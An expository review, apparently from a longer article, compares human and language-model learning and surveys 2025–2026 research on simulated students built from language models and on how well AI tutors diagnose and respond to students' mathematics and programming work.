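The comparison is fairer when a model is trained on only as much language as a child hears. Researchers have done this since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition whose main tracks limit training data to 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the upper limit was chosen because children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically use a thousand to ten thousand times more.

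Models trained on such small datasets still generally do worse than people on tests of grammar, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which compared the strongest entries and related studies. The models had advantages that children lack. One model went through 100 million words ten times, or a billion words in total. The training text was also often not much like what children hear. In the winning entry of the second challenge, only about 10% of it was speech addressed to children.

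Teachers usually go from easy material to hard, and several teams tried the same with models, sorting the training text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. None of these orders helped consistently. Orders based on how each piece of text affects the model's own predictions had a substantial effect, but Bazin and colleagues note that these orders may not be psychologically realistic.

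The pace of learning differs too. Children learn words slowly at first and then faster and faster, and the 2026 study of word learning concludes that they get more out of each new word they hear as they grow. The language models it tested did not speed up in this way. Their gains followed the usual scaling pattern, in which each doubling of the data brings roughly the same proportional improvement. The researchers suggest that children's growing efficiency may explain why they need so much less language than the models do.

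Models and children also have some similarities in how they learn language. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. Children tended to learn words more readily when the models assigned those words higher probability. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar but less on meaning and knowledge of the world, which children can also learn about by seeing and touching things.

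Making a model more like people in one way can make it less like them in another. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that models trained on about as much language as a child encounters learned it better when their memory of earlier words faded, as human memory does. But those models were worse at predicting how long people take to read.

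These studies are all about learning a first language, which a student starting algebra has already done. They are evidence against the idea that a model's basic training resembles childhood, but they do not show how a trained model compares with a student learning a new method.

### Blocked and mixed practice

A teacher covering two kinds of problem can group them by kind (blocked practice) or shuffle them (mixed or interleaved practice). Which works better for people depends on the material. In one experiment on sorting lines into categories, blocked practice worked better by 0.47 standard deviations when a simple rule defined the categories, such as "short lines belong to A". When the categories depended on length and angle together, with no simple rule, mixed practice worked better by 0.33 standard deviations.

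Many psychologists explain such results with two kinds of learning. One works out rules quickly in working memory, and the other builds up habits slowly through trial and error. A neural network also learns in two ways, from examples in its input and by changing its parameters. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) asked whether these two ways would produce the same pattern of results.

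The first experiments used small networks that could learn only by changing their parameters. For both kinds of category, these networks did better with mixed practice. After a block of A and then a block of B, they had largely lost A, because learning B had changed the parameters that stored A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixed practice prevents it by returning to A before the network has lost A.

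Next, the researchers trained networks on 12,000 other sorting tasks to teach them to find a new rule from examples in the input. These networks reproduced both human results. When a simple rule existed, they found it from the examples, and blocked examples helped. When there was no simple rule, they made errors that changed their parameters, and mixed practice again worked better.

A second task tested whether learners could combine what they knew. Each of 25 coloured animals had a place on a five-by-five grid, with its colour determining the column and its species the row. Someone who has learned that blue means column 3 and that alligators go in row 2 can place a blue alligator without having seen one. People studied nine of the animals and then had to place the other 16. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people could do this, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed practice.

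GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also placed most of the unseen animals correctly after nine examples in the prompt, and they too did better when the examples were blocked. Both models did badly when the researchers rotated the grid so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates.

On these tasks, learning from a prompt resembles the way people learn rules, though the cause may differ. In the small networks, the advantage of blocking appeared because the 12,000 training tasks were blocked. Russin and colleagues suspect that ordinary writing had a similar effect on the language models, since writers tend to put related examples together. In people, the limits of working memory probably matter as well. The study used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are long out of date, and did not test whether changing a language model's parameters gives mixed practice an advantage.

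### Remembering and forgetting

The same study found that what is learned easily can be remembered poorly. The researchers randomly blocked the small networks' access to some of the examples in their input, roughly as a distraction takes up a person's working memory. The networks then learned more slowly and made more errors. But the errors led to larger changes in their parameters, so they did better when they later had to answer without examples. In earlier experiments, people also learned more slowly when they had more to keep in mind, but remembered more afterwards. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Frank explains that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory.

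A chatbot in ordinary use can learn from the prompt, but its parameters stay fixed, so a student who points out its mistake does not make it less likely to repeat that mistake in a new conversation. A student, by contrast, may remember a problem better because they struggled with it before correcting their mistake.

Students and models also forget differently. Students lose skills they don't use, so a tutor has to return to old material. Practising longer at first helps somewhat. Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun (2022) studied records from the tutoring program ALEKS and found that students who had to meet a higher standard before moving on retained more at first. A model left unused for a year would answer exactly as before. It loses skills when its developers train it on something else, so they often mix old material into new training.

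### Worked examples and self-explanation

Worked examples help beginners partly because they remove the need to search for a solution, and Sweller thought this search left little capacity for learning. A student following a worked solution can focus on why each step is there and, with practice, turn the example into a rule, as Anderson's theory describes.

A model can also follow a worked example in its prompt, but it does not learn a lasting rule from it, so the example does not help with later prompts that leave it out. Training on worked solutions has a lasting effect, and in experiments by Goudarzi and colleagues the method carried over to problems on another topic, as teachers hope it will for students.

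Students learn more from an example if they explain it to themselves. Michelene Chi and colleagues found that good students did this more often when they studied worked examples. A student who asks themselves why the tension in a rope is the same on both sides of a pulley may discover that they don't know, and can then find out.

A model's nearest counterpart to self-explanation is its reasoning trace. Writing out the steps can help it solve the current problem, because it can use them when generating later tokens. When developers train a model on checkable problems, successful traces also change its parameters, so the model learns from its own working. But the training rewards everything in a trace that ends in the right answer, including any faulty steps. A student's self-explanation is useful largely because it can expose a gap in understanding, even when the answer is right.

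A model can also learn to explain a skill separately from learning to do it. This seems to have happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which described carrying the 1 in a sum it had worked out another way. Students can also recite a procedure they don't use, but working through an explanation is one way they acquire the skill, whereas this model could already add by its own method when it described someone else's.

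## Models that play the part of a student

Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying the 1 but did not add that way itself. To play a student who has never learned to carry, a model has to avoid using a method it knows and keep making the mistakes that come from not knowing how to carry. It should improve only when someone teaches it. Developers call a model in this role a simulated student.

### Why developers want them

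*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several uses for simulated students. Trainee teachers get few chances to practise, and their early mistakes affect real children. With a simulated student, they can try the same conversation several times. Test writers can try out questions before any student sees them. Developers of tutoring programs can run thousands of conversations cheaply and train a tutor by rewarding it whenever the simulated student succeeds.

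Learners can also teach a simulated student. People who explain a subject to someone else tend to work harder at it and understand it better. But classmates who teach each other may reinforce each other's misconceptions, and hiring an expert to play the student for every learner costs too much.

These uses need different kinds of realism. To try out a question, a developer needs a realistic mix of right and wrong answers at one moment. To train a tutor, the developer also needs the simulated student to change as a real one would after each kind of help. Both are difficult because a model trained to be good at almost everything has to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject, a problem Yuan and colleagues call the competence paradox. For example, strong models told to answer an exam as weak students lost only about a percentage point of accuracy.

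### Four ways to make one

The simplest way to make a model play a student is to tell it to act as one, such as a beginner in chemistry. A written profile of what the student knows is more specific. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, describe the profile of Raphael, a simulated third-grader who has just answered 351 to 325 − 74. Raphael knows his subtraction facts up to 20 and understands place value, but always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. If a teacher explains borrowing, he may follow the directions for a while, but the profile requires him to return to his own method on the next problem.

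The other two methods change the model's parameters. Developers can train the model further on students' answers or on artificial examples of their errors. They can also use machine unlearning, which trains the model to stop giving correct answers on chosen topics, and then teach it those topics again.

### Thinking aloud like a beginner

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo tested a plain role instruction in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*. They used 630 recorded utterances from ten university students who thought aloud while calculating quantities in chemical reactions. At each step, GPT-4.1 had to play a novice and produce the next utterance. In one condition it saw only what the student had just said. In the other it also saw the problem, the student's entries and the tutoring program's feedback.

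A program then scored how close in meaning the model's utterance was to the student's, with 1 for identical meaning and about 0 for unrelated sentences. The average was 0.16 with the short context and 0.19 with the longer one. The model's utterances also followed more smoothly from the preceding context, with similarity scores higher than the students' by 0.22 for the short context and 0.44 for the longer one. When a student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and went through a whole solution.

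The low similarity scores are hard to interpret because the study did not measure how similar two students would be at the same step. A two-word remark also gives the program little to match. The smoothness is clearer evidence, although part of the 0.44 probably comes from the model repeating details of the problem that a student had no reason to read out.

A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same pattern. The sample was small, with ten people and one subject, and the prompts were deliberately minimal, naming the role and the task but not describing how beginners talk. The results therefore show what these models do by default, and a more detailed prompt might work better.

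### Predicting the next step

In the same study, GPT-4.1 estimated how likely the student was to get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of steps, but the model's average estimate was 69% with the short context and 83% with the longer one.

Estimates can be useful even when all of them are too high, as long as they are higher for steps that students get right than for steps they get wrong. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model scored 0.53 and 0.57. The 0.53 could be due to chance.

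When the model had to answer yes or no, it overestimated success by only 0.06 and 0.20, but its answers were right just 54% and 53% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 64% of the time. The longer context may have increased the overestimates by making the step easier for the model itself, which would resemble the expert blind spot. A tutor that relied on such estimates would withdraw help too early.

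### Replying to a tutor

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school students on the mathematics platform Eedi. At each turn, a model read the chat so far and wrote the student's next message. The researchers compared this with the real message, mostly using other models as judges. The table shows how often the two matched.

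| Simulated student | Same kind of move, such as answering or asking | Both right or both wrong | Same error, when the student was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a role instruction | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of how this student behaved in the chat | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on real chats | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| The same Llama model, trained further to score well on the study's measures | 68% | 58% | 5% |

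Training on real chats made a small model better than GPT-4.1 at predicting what type of action a student would take next. GPT-4.1 was slightly better at matching whether the student's answer was right, but mainly because both it and the students usually answered correctly. None of the methods reproduced the student's error well, even when the prompt included a summary that revealed much of the error.

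The models' style also differed from the students'. Students' messages averaged 4.1 words, compared with 10.9 for GPT-4.1 when it had an example chat to imitate and 2.3 for the last model in the table. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

Predicting the exact error a particular child is about to make is a hard test. A classmate of similar ability would often fail it, and Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the highest achievable score. A simulated student that fails this test could still be believable as a different kind of student.

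### Whether a misconception survives a correction

A simulated student's response should depend on the tutor's explanation. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this by giving models a wrong answer to defend and then varying the feedback. Suppose a student takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 182 − 125 = 63 instead of 57. Targeted feedback would explain borrowing. Misaligned feedback would address a misconception the student does not have, and generic feedback would say only that 63 is wrong.

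The researchers expected a faithful simulated student to correct the answer after targeted feedback but usually not after the other two kinds. They measured this with the selective flip score:

S = T − (M + G) / 2

Here T, M and G are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student who responds only to the right explanation scores 1, and one who responds equally to any correction scores 0. The table shows four of the seven models on arithmetic problems.

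| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning mode | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14, even on questions from Eedi or when prompted to consider whether the feedback applied. The models seem to treat any correction as a cue to solve the problem again. When the researchers first asked for the reasoning behind the wrong answer, several of the stronger models gave an explanation that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it as soon as they got feedback.

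The prompt gave the model the wrong answer but did not name the misconception, so the model had to infer what it was supposed to believe. The researchers also did not test real students, who would probably not score 1 either. A child told only that 63 is wrong might check the work and find the mistake. But a student who recovers more than 90% of the time after being told only that the answer is wrong would make almost any tutor look effective.

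### When the prompt states the misconception

Models can follow a misconception quite well when the prompt describes it. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models 60 questions about what short Python programs do, two for each of 30 known misconceptions. One program checks whether a list contains anything and whether its first item is 1. If the list is empty, Python skips the second check and the program prints "safe". A beginner who thinks Python always runs both checks would expect an error.

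When told to answer with the misconception, the six models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the matching wrong answer 85% to 97% of the time. The general version of Qwen3 30B did so 87% of the time, but Qwen3-coder 30B, a model specialised for programming, did so only 45% of the time and usually gave the right answer instead. Yeltekin and Bauer attribute the difference to the coding models' training on correct code. The evidence is mixed, because among the smallest Qwen models the coding version followed the misconception more often than the general one (53% against 38%).

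The task was easier than a tutoring conversation because the wrong answer was already among the options, each question stood alone, and nobody challenged the model's answer. Another model wrote the questions from descriptions of the misconceptions, and no students took the test.

A model has more difficulty maintaining a student's profile in conversation. Xu and colleagues studied transcripts of teachers practising with Raphael and two other simulated children, a first-grader adding small numbers and a fifth-grader identifying a mystery powder. One teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. Raphael's method gives 315, because he would take 2 from 3 in the tens column, but the model gave the correct answer, 295.

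The researchers call this competence leakage. They analysed 130 transcripts containing 3,339 utterances by the simulated children, 488 of which human reviewers had marked as breaking the profile. The researchers chose only transcripts with at least one such violation, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often profiles fail in general.

In the subtraction task, 67% of violations involved knowledge the child should not have had, and another 12% involved inappropriate self-awareness, such as Raphael recognising his own mistake. The figures for the powder task were 55% and 11%. In the first-grade task they were 37% and 8%, so most violations there were of other kinds. A simulated child can also fail at something the profile lists as mastered.

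The researchers then took the questions that had triggered leaks in the two older children's tasks and reran them on several models. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had played both children, broke the profile again.

| What the model received | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 62% | 22% |
| The original conversation, then the question | 88% to 90% | 37% to 47% |
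| A new conversation with its own replies, then the question | 70% | 33% |

Leaks were more common in conversation, so testing a simulated student with single questions can make it look more reliable than it is. The increase was fairly small in the new conversations, which are the closest to normal use. The original conversations may have contained earlier slips that the model then imitated.

More capable models generally leaked less in Xu and colleagues' study, but stronger models were the least selective in the experiment by Do and colleagues. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues gave their models a detailed profile to follow, and stronger models tend to follow instructions better. Do and colleagues gave theirs only a wrong answer, which stronger models are better at replacing with the right one. Extra reasoning did not reliably help in either study. With high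 reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions but more in conversations.

### Training on students' errors

Training can teach a model an error more firmly than a prompt can, but the error may spread. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated algebra problems with correct and incorrect worked solutions. In one misconception, a student multiplies only the first term in a bracket. For 3(x + 3) = 15, this gives 3x + 3 = 15 and x = 4 instead of the correct x = 2.

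The researchers trained three small models on one misconception at a time. As a model learned the error, it also began to fail on problems where the misconception should not apply. By contrast, a real student who mishandles brackets can usually still solve x + 5 = 9. Adding correct examples to the training largely fixed this problem in the models for most misconceptions, and one correct example for every four wrong ones could be enough.

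Training on ten misconceptions together did not cause the same damage. The models learned to produce each error on request, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. But they needed hundreds of examples of each error. With 80 examples of each, they learned only one of the ten reliably, and a single class would struggle to provide even that many.

The models needed worked steps to reproduce students' errors reliably. When Liu and colleagues trained models on wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the intended error less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. School records usually contain only final answers, so the data that is easiest for developers to get may be the least useful for training models to imitate students' errors.

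Training can also make a simulated student more selective about feedback. Do and colleagues raised the selective flip score of Qwen3-4B by 0.56 on arithmetic and 0.25 on Eedi questions, and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.45 and 0.09. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples to match the researchers' rule about when a student should accept feedback, so the models learned that rule and not how real students react.

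Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained a model on records of many real learners, then made a separate version for each of 60 learners of chess, English writing or mathematics. The chess versions predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with a role instruction. They also scored 0.91 for changing to the recommended move after a coach's explanation, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.72.

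Predicting players' real moves more accurately is good evidence that the model imitates them better. The score for responding to coaching isn't good evidence of this, because it measures whether the model reaches the right answer rather than what the player would have done. A simulated student that accepted every correction would get a perfect score. The chess records came from ordinary online games, and a language model wrote the coach's explanations.

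Yang and colleagues also used their chess simulator to train a tutor. Human experts rated this tutor as more accurate and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. This is encouraging, but the experts judged the advice and did not test whether players improved.

### Removing knowledge and restoring it

A model playing a student cannot reveal a skill it no longer has. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) tried to remove skills from Mistral-7B, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They trained the model towards plausible wrong answers on the topics they wanted to remove, and included questions on other topics to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

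The original model got about 85% of the test questions right. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the researchers used 10% of the questions on the target topics to remove knowledge from the model, and below 50% when they used 40% or more. The model then recovered part of the loss, either by training on the removed questions and answers or through lessons from another model acting as coach. It recovered less fully when the researchers had removed more. Between rounds of coaching, they trained the model on the conversation, so its parameters changed, unlike those of a chatbot in ordinary use.

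In one example, the weakened model described a Python command for linking two error messages as a way to hide the original error for security. After coaching, it explained the command correctly. The first answer looks like a student's misconception, but the removal process trained the model towards wrong answers without checking that real beginners give them. A weakened model can therefore get the same score as a beginner while making different kinds of mistakes.

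Accuracy on the removed topics also cannot show whether the method damaged anything else. Song and colleagues claim in their abstract that the weakened models were more like novices than models that were only told to play a role, but they list that comparison as future work. It is therefore unclear whether removing knowledge works better than giving a model a detailed profile.

### Which uses tolerate an imperfect imitation

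The safest use of simulated students is to find faults in a tutor. If the tutor makes an arithmetic mistake or gives away an answer in a simulated conversation, that is a real fault, even if the student was unrealistic. Such tests cannot show that the tutor has no faults, because real students may behave in ways that simulated ones never do.

A rough imitation of students can also be enough to estimate how difficult questions are, because only the overall pattern of answers has to match that of real students. Simulated students with specified skills estimated difficulty well for fraction subtraction, and developers can check the estimates once real students have answered some of the questions.

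A trainee teacher can use an imperfect simulated student to practise asking questions, especially if an experienced teacher reviews the conversation. It is less suitable for practising explanations, because a simulated student that seems to understand after any correction could lead the trainee to think that vague feedback works.

When a learner teaches a simulated student, most of the benefit comes from the learner's own explaining, so the simulated student's progress need not be realistic in every detail. But the simulated student must not reveal the answer, because the learner could then accept it and stop explaining.

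Errors in the simulated student's behaviour matter much more when comparing teaching methods, because the result depends on how the student responds to each method. In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) trained a tutor to choose among six kinds of help. To stop their simulated student from accepting every correction, they kept a written record of which pieces of knowledge it had mastered, lacked or misunderstood. After each message from the tutor, one model call updated the record and another used it to produce the student's answer.

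These simulated students had solved 4% of a set of school word problems before any tutoring, and 73% after up to five messages from the new tutor. The figure was 66% with a tutor that always gave worked examples, but only 8% with one that always gave short hints and 7% with one that always asked students to explain their reasoning.

Real students often learn by explaining, but the simulated students had little chance to. Their record was meant to change only when the tutor's message gave them a reason, and worked examples supplied the missing method directly. The ranking may therefore reflect the design of the simulated student as much as the value of each kind of help. Ambati and colleagues state that their results "do not demonstrate human learning".

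*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Fourteen used simulated students, ten measured learning in people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. The reviewers warn that the usual faults of simulated students, such as pretended confusion and leaked knowledge, all make the tutor look better than it is. Training a tutor on such students can make this worse, because the tutor may learn what works on that simulator.

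A tutor's success with simulated students shows that its messages lead a model to produce better answers. In most of these simulations the model's parameters never change, so the improvement exists only in the conversation or in a written record. A person who has learned from a tutor can solve a similar problem later without looking at the tutor's messages. Only a test with real students working without help can show whether they learned from the tutor.

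## How model tutors respond to a student's work

A test after tutoring can show that students learned too little, but not where the tutor went wrong, so researchers look at how the tutor handles a student's answer. In each turn, the tutor has to solve the problem, find the error in the student's reasoning, choose a response, and then judge the student's reply. A model that can solve nearly every problem may still do the other three steps badly.

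### One mistake from start to finish

*Mind the Knowledge Gap* (Li, Morley and Zaki, 2025) proposes a way to test whether AI tutors can detect misconceptions. It gives the example of a student who writes 1/4 + 1/3 = 2/7. The problem is easy to solve, since 3/12 + 4/12 = 7/12.

Comparing a student's answer of 2/7 for 1/4 + 1/3 with the correct answer, 7/12, shows that the student is wrong, but finding out why is harder. The student has probably added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately, and students can have different reasons for doing this. One may be copying the rule for multiplying fractions, which does treat top and bottom separately. Another may be thinking of scores. A footballer who scores one penalty out of four and then one out of three has scored two out of seven, so the student's method is correct for combining scores but not for adding fractions.

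The best response depends on why the student made the mistake. Li, Morley and Zaki suggest pointing out what the student seems to have done, explaining that fractions need a common denominator, and asking for the lowest one for 4 and 3. That suits a student who has mixed up two rules. A student who is thinking of penalties may first need to see that both fractions must be parts of the same whole. Either student might notice the problem if the tutor asked whether 2/7 is more or less than 1/3, because it is less even though the student added 1/4 to 1/3.

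Suppose the student answers "12" and writes 2/12. The denominator is right, but the student has left the top numbers unchanged. A tutor that only checks for "12" will move on too soon, while one that only checks the final answer may explain common denominators again, although the student has just found one. Asking how many twelfths make a quarter would be more useful. If the tutor has already shown the working, a reply of 7/12 is weak evidence that the student understands, so the tutor still needs to set a new sum, such as 2/5 + 1/2. The old rule of adding the top numbers and adding the bottom numbers would give 3/7 instead of 9/10.

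### Correct answers and correct tutoring

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) tested solving and tutoring separately. They used a conventional tutoring program to generate college algebra problems, gave them to ChatGPT models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and compared the models' solutions with the program's. The models got 85.5% of the final answers right. People then posed as students and asked the models for help. About 90% of these conversations contained high-quality support, but only 56.6% were entirely correct.

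At least a third of the conversations must have combined good support with an error (90% − 56.6% = 33.4%). A student may find such an error hard to spot because the explanation around it is clear and helpful.

A model has more chances to make an error in a conversation than in a single answer, so the figures do not show that the models were worse at algebra when they tutored. If 89% of a tutor's messages are correct and its errors are independent, only about 56% of its five-message conversations will be free of errors.

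Those models are now obsolete, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in algebra. But they can still be wrong about the student when their math is correct, for example when they tell the student who wrote 2/12 to find a common denominator.

### Steering students away from a valid method

Sometimes the student has made no mistake but uses a different method from the tutor's. For example, a student may solve the problem about Ted's wages by working backwards, and the tutor may still insist on an equation.

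*MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) measured how often model tutors do this in programming. The paper collects 150 problems, each with three correct solutions that differ in speed. A typical problem is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The slowest method, brute force, tries every pair, and a list of 1,000 numbers has 499,500 pairs. A faster method sorts the list and works inwards from both ends. The fastest goes through the list once and keeps the numbers it has seen in a lookup table. In one example, a tutor acknowledged that the student's method of working inwards was valid but still directed the student to the lookup table.

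The students in the study were simulated. Each one asked for help and then proposed a method, which was always different from any method the tutor had opened with. Cen and Sonkar classified the tutor's next reply and calculated a solution support rate:

support rate = (replies that follow the student's method + replies that give general advice) / all replies

The student gave either a correct or a mistaken reason for the method. The tutor opened with either advice or a question such as "What have you tried so far?" The table shows the support rates for four models. General advice counts as support because it applies to any method.

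| Tutor | Correct reason, advice first | Correct reason, question first | Mistaken reason, advice first | Mistaken reason, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 34% | 53% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47% | 59% | 51% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 46% | 41% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 51% | 42% | 42% |

A tutor that picked at random among the three methods and general advice would score 50%, so even the best of these rates is low. When the student's reason was correct, every model except Llama supported the student more often if the conversation opened with a question. The question-first results are also the fairer test, because in the other conversations a tutor that redirected the student may have been sticking to a method it had already recommended.

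The tutors' timing was also poor. When a student has just finished a solution, the tutor has a good opportunity to introduce a faster one. Cen and Sonkar scored the tutor's next message +1 if it moved to a faster method, −1 if it moved to a slower one and 0 otherwise. Tutors often stayed with the finished solution when a faster one existed, and sometimes led the student to a slower one.

Redirecting a student can be reasonable, for example in a lesson on lookup tables. A tutor could also reach a support rate of 100% by giving only general advice, without ever discussing the student's idea. In the study, gpt-oss-120b wrote the students' reasons, acted as one of the tutors and classified every tutor's replies, including its own.

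### Ratings of human and model tutors

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies to the same mistakes in 296 school mathematics dialogues. The 2,444 replies came from expert tutors, seven models and, for 76 of the dialogues, a novice tutor. Human annotators had scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it identified the mistake, showed where it was, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. Experts scored well above novices, and the larger models came close to the experts.

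The models' replies differed in style, though. According to a program trained to recognise teaching moves, they pressed students less for accuracy and for reasons. With the fraction sum, "How did you get the 7?" presses for a reason, while "So you added 4 and 3 to get 7" restates the student's idea. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun conclude that models also restate too little, but their evidence on this is unclear. In their results section, they describe restating as more common in models, then report that every model scored below the experts on it.

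The models' replies were also longer, more polite and harder to read. *Comparing Behavioral Patterns of LLM and Human Tutors* (Kucheria, Sawhney and Hellas, 2025) likewise found that models and people choose different tutoring actions and write replies of different complexity. According to Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's summary of that study, human tutors tend to do one thing at a time, while models more often combine several kinds of feedback in one message.

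A reply can score full marks on the four scales without making the student think much. "You added the denominators. Change the fractions to 3/12 and 4/12, then add" identifies the mistake, locates it, gives guidance and sets the next step, but leaves the student only 3 + 4 to work out. Still, annotators tended to give higher scores to replies that pressed for reasons or restated the student's idea, and lower scores to more polite replies. These are only associations, so making a model ask more questions would not necessarily improve its replies.

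In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 35 people with teaching experience compared human and model tutors without knowing which was which. They read 210 pairs of conversations about word problems, and five people judged each pair. The model tutor did better on engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness, although the difference in engagement was not statistically significant. Its advantage was largest in empathy, where 80% of the raters chose it more often than the human tutor.

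The raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation, and they often disagreed with one another. Their judgements of conciseness did not closely follow length. The model's conversation had a 74% chance of being rated more concise when it was the shorter one, compared with only 40% for the human's when that was shorter. Raters may have judged conciseness by how focused the messages seemed, or general fluency may have influenced all four ratings.

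The student in every conversation was a model. The human tutors had been asked to behave as they would with a real student, but they may have found it hard to be warm or encouraging towards a program.

### Two Cambridge studies

In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported that teaching mathematics with AI is "fast and largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported that one AI tool had difficulty giving high-quality feedback, so the study assessed feedback as well as accuracy. Neither summary gives a difference in test scores, so it is safer to read "less effective" as a criticism of the teaching than as a measured loss of learning. The result fits those of Gupta and colleagues, in which good mathematics did not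 guarantee good tutoring.

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan ran a separate experiment at the University of Cambridge, which appeared at about the same time. They aimed to study effort, perseverance, resilience and willingness to take on challenges, according to University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025). 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the results. Students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked on hard mathematics questions in two 20-minute rounds. They had help from Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human tutor or an internet search with AI features turned off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints rather than answers.

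Students with a human tutor solved the most questions, and their difficulty ratings fell the most between rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with a human tutor. Afterwards, 5.8% of the human-tutored students felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those who searched the internet. With 154 usable questionnaires, these percentages correspond to about 3, 10 and 16 students, so they are imprecise. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to try harder problems later.

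Students may have put in the extra effort because the AI tutor helped them to persist, or because its help was less useful. In *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, a commentary on the study, Downes (2026) suggests that human tutors may be better at motivating and challenging students, or that machines may offer a different kind of support. Ennion thinks teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them.

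### Why the verdicts differ

The studies judged different parts of a tutor's work.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Result for model tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulsalam and Aroyehun | Trained annotators | One reply to a mistake | Larger models close to experts |
| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | People with teaching experience | The first five turns with a simulated student | Preferred on all four qualities |
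| Ennion and McLellan | Students, plus a count of solved questions | Two rounds of work on hard questions | More effort, but fewer questions solved than with a human tutor |

A single reply can show whether a tutor has found the mistake and chosen a reasonable response, but not how the tutor would respond if the student then answered "12" and wrote 2/12. A five-turn conversation shows a little more, but simulated students tend to accept almost any correction, so a poor explanation may seem to work. A real student who is still confused will get stuck again, and the tutor then has to notice and try something else.

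Judging tutors by reading their conversations also favours qualities that are visible in the text. Models write fluent, polite and complete messages, and a reader who already understands fractions can easily follow a long explanation that a student may not be able to follow. Text-only comparisons also remove much of the information a human tutor can use, such as a student's pause or worried face.

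The human tutors differed too. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun found a large gap between experts and novices, so the same model could do better than novices and worse than experts. The model tutors also differed. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 with added safeguards, while the students in Ennion and McLellan's experiment used Khan Academy's tutor. So the positive ratings and the less favourable results with students can both be right.

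### Improving the diagnosis

Developers can make a tutor check a student's steps before it writes a reply. This helps because models are good at producing solutions, but following a student's solution is a different task, since the student may make a mistake at any line. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes a system that divides feedback into separate stages, which instructors can edit without programming. Instructors can also supply some of the intermediate steps themselves. Imperial College London has put a version on its homework platform. The system's feedback on early undergraduate homework was comparable to that of human experts, but it had significant gaps on a small set of harder and more unusual questions.

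This is evidence for the whole system, so it does not show how much the separate checks contributed. A tutor that treats a prepared solution as the only correct method may mark a valid alternative as a mistake.

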